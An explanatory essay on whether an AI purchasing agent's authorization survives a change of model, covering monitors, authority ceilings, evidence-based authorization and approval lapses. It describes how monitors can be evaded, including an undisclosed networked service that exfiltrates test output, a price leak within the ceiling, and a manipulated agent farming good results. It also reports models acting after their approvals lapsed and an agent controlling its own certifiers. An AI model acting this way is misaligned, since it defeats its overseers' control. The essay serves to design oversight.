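Article 8, on controlled deployment, requires a firm to set limits before an algorithm goes live. These limits cover the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it holds and the number of trading venues it uses. For the purchasing delegate, the limits would cover the kinds of goods it buys, the price, value and number of its contracts, its total outstanding commitments and the number of suppliers it deals with. The article does not require the firm to raise the limits in stages.

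Other parts carry over less well. Article 6 requires firms to check that an algorithm works correctly with the trading venue's system, but suppliers have no equivalent system to connect to. Under Article 9, the European Commission requires firms to review and validate their algorithms every year, but a delegate's model may not last that long. Articles 5 to 8 do not define a substantial update, although a change of model would surely be one. They also do not specify how closely the updated algorithm must match the old one.

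The person who authorises the update works for the investment firm, and these articles give the firm's clients no say in it. If a separate company ran the purchasing delegate, a rule copied from Article 5 would let that company approve its own model change without asking the head of purchasing.

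## When should an authorization carry over in the middle of an engagement?

Suppose the new model has passed every test by day 49 and the company is ready to give it the four open negotiations. The head of purchasing granted the delegate its authority a year earlier, when the old model was running it, and nobody has asked whether the grant extends to a different model. Passing the tests doesn't settle that, just as being well qualified doesn't entitle a buyer to sign contracts for a company that hasn't appointed them. Conversely, a mandate that lets the deployer use any model would cover even one that overpays on every contract.

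Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use the term *authorization continuity* for the question of whether a grant remains valid after the agent holding it has changed. By "agent" they mean the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. They argue that a grant can lapse even if the change gives the agent no new powers. For example, if a principal had authorised only models from one provider, switching providers would end the grant, even if the new model could spend the same sums from the same accounts.

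### The ceiling and the envelope

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the principal sets three things when granting authority. The *effect ceiling*, B, is the limit on what the delegate may bring about. The *active authority* is the part of B that the delegate may use at a given moment, and the principal sets its starting value. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change the agent can undergo without ending the grant.

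For the purchasing delegate, the ceiling might be contracts of up to $20,000 each with no exclusivity clause. The envelope might include writing new notes and moving to a tested model from the same vendor, but not gaining a new payment tool or passing work to other agents.

A monitor, meaning software that the delegate cannot alter, enforces both. If a change falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the delegate's next consequential action, however small that action is. If the change falls inside, the grant stands, and the monitor only has to work out how much authority the delegate may use now. Active authority can shrink at any time. It can grow only when evidence meets a condition that the principal set in the grant. Either way, the monitor applies a *clamp*:

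P_active = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. If the system proposes a $10,000 limit for the new model and the evidence supports it, the limit takes effect. If the system proposes $25,000, the clamp reduces the limit to $20,000. Only a new grant from the head can change B. The staged rollout fits this scheme because its caps raise the new model's active authority in steps under a fixed ceiling.

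If a mandate doesn't mention changes of model, its envelope doesn't list them, so under this rule the grant would lapse when the model changed. That would surprise some principals. They can prevent the lapse by stating in the mandate which replacements they accept and on what conditions.

### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove a *non-amplification theorem*: no change to the agent can produce an effect outside the ceilings that the principal issued. The proof is a short chain, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

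Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_active ⊆ B

Eff(a) is the set of effects an action actually has, and Req(a) is the set of requested effects visible to the monitor. The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) lies within the active authority, and the clamp keeps the active authority within the ceiling. So if Req(a) always includes Eff(a), the real effects of every admitted action also lie within the ceiling. This holds whichever model is running, because no step of the argument depends on the model.

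The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Every consequential action passes through the monitor.
- The monitor's view of a request never leaves out a real effect.
- Any authority that the delegate passes to another agent stays within a ceiling.
- The delegate cannot tamper with the monitor.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet in purchasing. A monitor lets a contract through if it does not recognise a disguised exclusivity clause, and a purchase split across several contracts also passes unless the ceiling limits total spending too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that human approval has the same problem, because someone who approves actions one at a time cannot see that a permitted action completes something they had forbidden.

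Zhang and Zhang describe how the assumption can fail unnoticed. Suppose an agent may run software tests but may not use the network. Someone adds a networked service, and the agent's software loads it without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a test that sends its output to an outside server. The monitor still classifies this as a local test and approves it every time.

The theorem also covers only single effects. The ceiling allows the delegate to read the company's maximum price and to email suppliers. A new model that emailed the maximum price to a supplier would ruin the negotiation while staying within the ceiling.

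### Why good results cannot raise the ceiling

Under *earned autonomy*, an agent gains authority by performing well. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but not as a way to raise the ceiling, because the agent often produces the evidence of its own performance. Suppose the delegate gets a higher limit after 20 contracts without a complaint. A supplier that has learned to manipulate the model could let 20 small orders go smoothly and then send the contract it wanted approved. With a fixed ceiling of $20,000, the head has already accepted that much risk per contract. If good performance can raise the ceiling, the company risks as much per contract as the highest limit the delegate can earn.

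The same reasoning applies to the lower caps. A $2,000 cap protects against a manipulated delegate only if the delegate's own conduct cannot lift it, for example because lifting it requires the head's signature or a test that the delegate cannot run on itself. A cap that lifts automatically after a clean month limits the cost of ordinary mistakes until then, but it does not protect against a manipulated delegate.

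A strong replay can therefore justify letting the new model use more of the existing mandate sooner, but not raising the limit to $30,000, even if the new model is plainly the better negotiator. The head may well decide to raise the limit because of that result, but that would be a new grant of authority.

Zhang and Zhang give a proof but no experiment. They don't know how often grants go stale in practice or how often their rule would suspend a harmless change, and they give no method for choosing the ceiling. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that a test should count the invalid grants that stayed in force and the valid ones that the system revoked, and measure the burden of asking again.

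### How other policies treat a change of model

Zhang and Zhang compare their scheme with five existing policies. The table applies each one to a delegate whose model changes while everything else stays the same.

| Policy | What happens to the grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session-wide access | It continues | No change ever ends it, and it has no ceiling |
| Per-action confirmation | The principal approves each action, as before | The principal faces the largest number of prompts |
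| Exact-state binding | It ends | It also ends whenever the delegate saves a note |
| Tool-manifest binding | It continues, because the list of tools is the same | It misses changes of model, memory and task |
| Earned autonomy | It depends on whether the new model keeps the old one's level | Good performance can raise the final limit |

Exact-state binding is unworkable for a delegate that writes notes after every email, because each note changes its state and so revokes its authorization. Tool-manifest binding is the most likely to mislead a careful deployer, because it revokes an authorization when the delegate's tools change but not when its model does.

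*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about model changes. An agent that gets a new model version is suspended until it passes a new validation, and agents in the two highest risk tiers can get no waiver. The scheme monitors an agent by comparing its reasoning with a recorded baseline, and a baseline from the old model may be meaningless for the new one. Without the suspension, the monitor could raise false alarms or, worse, appear to be working when it was not.

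### When sound evidence no longer applies

The purchasing company's tests of the old model are still an accurate record of how that model behaved, but they don't describe the new one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) builds an authorization scheme on this distinction. In this scheme, evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and has not expired, and *applicable* if its conditions match the present situation. Only evidence that is both can support authority.

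The software records which evidence supports which claims about the agent, and which powers depend on those claims. When something changes, it sets aside the evidence that no longer applies, checks which claims still have support, and uses the principal's policy to work out what the agent may now do. The agent's powers can never exceed the limit the principal declared.

In Shajari's example, a trading agent moves to a less tested model. The old evaluation no longer applies, so it can't support the claim that the model is reliable. Under one trader's policy, the agent may still analyse shares and make recommendations but may not place orders. A trader willing to take more risk might allow simulated trades, or real ones that a person approves.

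An agent's authority can also shrink when the agent has not changed, for instance because the market has become more volatile than it was during testing. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be many suppliers starting to use disguised exclusivity clauses.

Shajari describes three responses to a changed agent, which a deployer can combine:

- **Requalify first.** The purchasing delegate only drafts messages until the new model has passed its tests.
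- **Keep the powers whose evidence still applies.** The software that blocks large commitments has not changed, so its record still counts. The evidence that the delegate recognises exclusivity clauses came from the old model and does not.
- **Continue where the evidence already covers the new agent.** A company that replayed and shadowed the new model before the switch has evidence about that model.

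The third response rewards a company for testing early. But Shajari's scheme has no separate rule for whether a grant of authority carries over after a change. It determines how much authority the evidence supports, but not whether the principal agreed to have this model at all. So the company also needs something like Zhang and Zhang's envelope.

### The trading tests

Shajari tested the scheme on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. Before the change, the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000 without approval, under a declared ceiling of $30,000 per order. Afterward, the agent could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000. It regained its earlier authority when the market returned to the evaluated conditions. Another test applied two policies to the same loss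 of evidence. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed no live trading, while the tolerant one still allowed live trading up to $5,000.

Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, although Shajari doesn't report the new limits. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect on that authority, as intended. The software blocked trades that the principal had not listed, and it stopped an order approved before a cut in authority from reaching the broker.

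These tests show that the software follows its rules. Shajari wrote the scheme, the software that implements it and the tests, and supplied each change to the software instead of requiring the software to detect it. The tests therefore don't show whether the rules are complete, whether a real change would go undetected, or whether the scheme works outside trading. They also don't cover raising an agent's authority from a low starting point, as the purchasing company's rollout does.

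### Refusing actions approved under the old arrangement

The system blocked the order by checking a version number, which Shajari calls an *authority epoch*. The number goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. Each approved action carries the number current at the time of approval. If the number has since changed, the system refuses the action and requires a new approval.

Suppose the old model places a $16,000 order on Friday and the order waits in a queue. On Saturday, the company switches models and cuts the limit to $2,000, which raises the authorization number from 41 to 42. On Monday, the payment system refuses the order. But if the old model emailed its acceptance to the supplier on Friday, the company may already be bound by a contract. The check therefore belongs before the acceptance email is sent. Shajari makes a similar point, that a deployment has to name the point at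 which it can still stop an action, because a later change of number can't undo what an outside firm has accepted.

The number also changes only if somebody notices that the agent has changed, which is hard when a vendor reroutes requests. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* advises operators to log the exact model identifier with every decision, but Zhang and Zhang warn that some changes on the provider's side may stay hidden. A hidden change defeats the envelope but not the spending limit, which the software enforces whichever model is running.

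Agent products already mishandle old approvals. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three such products. In 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent took. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would stop when an approval lapsed. Without a notice, all five models mostly completed their tasks, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In a separate set of programming tasks, a publishing system that checked only the files let through all 12 releases whose approval Santos-Grueiro had withdrawn, while one that also checked the approval blocked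 them all. The new model should therefore receive a list of lapsed approvals, but software has to enforce those lapses.

A handover can also duplicate authority by accident. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the full grant, the pair can spend 200. In their scheme, successors divide whatever remains, and a replacement happens in a single step, so the old and new agents can never both act. The purchasing company's two models both act during the canary, so they need a shared budget record. Going back to the old model does not restore any budget the new one has spent.

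### Certificates and changes declared in advance

An outside body could decide whether a changed agent keeps its permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes *autonomy certificates*, which a government agency, nonprofit or company would issue. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, on a five-step scale defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The purchasing delegate fits the approver level because it works alone and asks the head about large commitments.

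To get a certificate, the developer submits the agent with evidence that it acts at the stated level and no higher, and the certifier runs its own private tests. The certificate covers a specific model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate it. The developer must then reapply, although the certifier may move faster if the update is minor.

Leaving the decision to a certifier would take it away from the party that wants the switch. But the certificate covers how much an agent does without asking, so a new model that asked at the right moments but overpaid for everything could still get one. A vendor that gives 14 days' notice, as Google did for Gemini 4 Argon, would also leave a certifier very little time.

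The faster route depends on knowing which updates are minor, and recent evidence suggests this is hard to judge from an update's purpose. Regulators have started to accept changes that a developer declares in advance, an approach similar to a transition envelope. The EU AI Act exempts some predetermined changes from a new assessment, and the FDA lets medical device makers specify future modifications beforehand. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates to language models stay within such declarations. They retrained models for one purpose, such as answering medical questions or following a new policy, and compared decisions before and after. Only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were within the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's answers on other subjects, while its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points.

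Usama and Qadir found a remedy, which was to train the updated model to keep the old one's decisions on a sample of ordinary inputs. They could then certify that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed. A company that rents its model can't do this, because the vendor controls the training. The method also worked only for outputs that resemble a choice between options. In open-ended conversation, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, even with no update to the model.

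It is therefore safer for the purchasing company to write an envelope that accepts any model that passes named tests, whatever the vendor calls the release. The envelope should not accept an update just because the vendor labels it "minor."

### The four open negotiations

Even if the head agrees that a tested model from the same vendor may take over the mandate in general, each open negotiation needs its own decision, because the new model would inherit the offers the old one has made.

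| Negotiation | What remains | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts, $1,800 | A delivery date | Finish on the old model | It should close within days |
| Cleaning, $12,000 | The supplier's own contract | Continue with lower limits | The new model can negotiate while a buyer reads and signs |
| Cartons, $14,000 | Price and delivery terms | Pause and ask the head | The old model hinted at flexible delivery |
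| Pallet wrap, $28,000 | Price and quantity | Carry on | The head has to approve the contract anyway |

Finishing on the old model avoids the question of continuity, because the agent has not changed. It also avoids what Goyal and Ray call a memory migration, which happens when an agent that relies on stored notes gets a new model. But the delegate must then close before day 60. If it hurries, it may accept a worse price, and a supplier that learns the date can wait. If the company is replacing the old model because suppliers can manipulate it, finishing on that model is the worst choice.

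Lower limits reduce what the company can lose through the new model, but they do not restore an authorisation that ended when the model changed. If the head had authorised only the old model, the new model's contracts would be unauthorised even under a $2,000 cap. The limits have to cover promises as well as payments, since an email can commit the company to weekly deliveries without spending anything.

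Pausing takes a day or two and some of the head's attention, and a quote may expire in the meantime. The request to the head should fit on one page and include the offers made so far, the next message the new model proposed in the shadow run, and the places where the two models would differ. The head can then decide what "flexible on delivery" meant, which neither model can determine from the notes alone.

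Letting the new model carry on with the pallet wrap negotiation makes sense because the head will see the final contract before it binds the company. A buyer should still read the model's first few messages, since it could annoy the supplier or concede too much well before then.

### The case for letting the grant carry over

Keeping the old model has its own risks, because its known weaknesses remain and attackers have had longer to study it. Stopping every engagement whenever a vendor updates a model would make the delegate useless for long negotiations.

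The strongest evidence against frequent requests for approval is that people often grant them without careful review. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people who use AI agents. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them what the command would do. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

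These studies mostly concern prompts that appear many times a day, so they are a good argument against confirming each action but a weak one against asking the head once per model change, which might happen two or three times a year. The argument is stronger for a company with 50 delegates on several vendors' models, which would ask far more often. *Options, Not Clicks* also tested a middle way, in which users approve a bounded type of action and the software reuses that consent. Users granted these limited permissions in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary prompts, and the software could allow 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking again. A transition envelope would do something similar for model changes.

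A company issues a new mandate when a different buyer takes over, but not each time the same buyer learns, gets tired or adopts a new bargaining style. Replacing a model is closer to a change of buyer, since two models with the same instructions and memory may still behave differently. Shajari also points out that firms can trust employees with discretion partly because employees have professional duties and careers to protect, and that an AI agent has neither.

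### The case for asking again

Some commitments, such as a two-year exclusivity clause, remain binding even after a return to the old model. Waiting a day for the head's answer does little harm by comparison.

The principal also can't count on noticing that a new model is worse. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with weaker agents got worse deals but rated them as equally fair. Kang and colleagues found that asking the model doesn't help either. A lack of complaints after a silent switch is therefore weak evidence that the new model is as good as the old one.

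The party that runs the tests often wants the switch. A deployer that charges a fixed fee gains from a cheaper model, and it also chooses the test cases, the judge and what to report. Zhu and Wang describe an extreme case in which several certifiers with different names approve a new agent, but that agent controls all of them. Their scheme therefore takes into account who controls each certifier. Shajari's requirement that the agent be unable to approve its own evidence is weaker, because a deployer with an interest in the switch could still approve it.

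The deployer's tests still have some value. The head could choose 30 of the replayed cases without telling the deployer which ones, and have a buyer judge them. That would take an afternoon and make selective reporting much harder.

### How much evidence, and who decides

The scale below is the author's synthesis. No source proposes these exact steps, and nobody has tested them. Each row requires the evidence from the row above, plus more. The dollar figures come from the invented example.

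| What the new model would do | Evidence needed first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Make small purchases that the company can reverse | No breach in the hard-limit tests and no serious error in a replay | The deployer, if the mandate allows a change of model, and it informs the principal |
| Sign contracts of up to $10,000 | Replay results within the principal's margin, a shadow run, and live contracts that a buyer has read | The principal, once for each new model |
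| Sign larger contracts or inherit open promises | A check by someone who does not gain from the switch, and a written list of the promises | The principal, separately for each inherited negotiation |
| Go beyond the ceiling, for example by accepting exclusivity | No test result is enough | The principal, through a new grant |

The old model's clean record can shorten testing in the first two rows, but only as far as the company has good reason to think the new model is no worse. The record should count for little in the third row, where a single mistake is expensive and the old model handled few similar cases.

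The principal should decide whether the authority passes to the new model, because the principal pays for the contracts. Before anyone proposes a replacement, the principal should set the ceiling, the envelope and the evidence required. The deployer should be able to reduce the delegate's authority or stop the delegate at any time without asking. Many principals, especially individuals, could not judge a replay report, so an outside certificate or a standard set of terms may be their only practical check.

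Other firms may also have a say. If the delegate logs in to a supplier's ordering site, the site's owner may object to automated use. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that neither the platform nor the user should have complete control over such access. Under their proposal, a platform could refuse an agent that failed set standards for security, user authorization and record-keeping, but could not refuse one that met them merely for being automated. A new model might have to meet those standards itself before it could use the account. The platform would still have no say over how much of the principal's money the agent may spend.

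The head may also fail to answer before day 60. The company should not treat silence as consent, because a deployer that wanted the switch could then get it by asking at a busy time. Until the head replies, the delegate can acknowledge suppliers' messages and prepare drafts, but a human buyer has to make any commitment that cannot wait.
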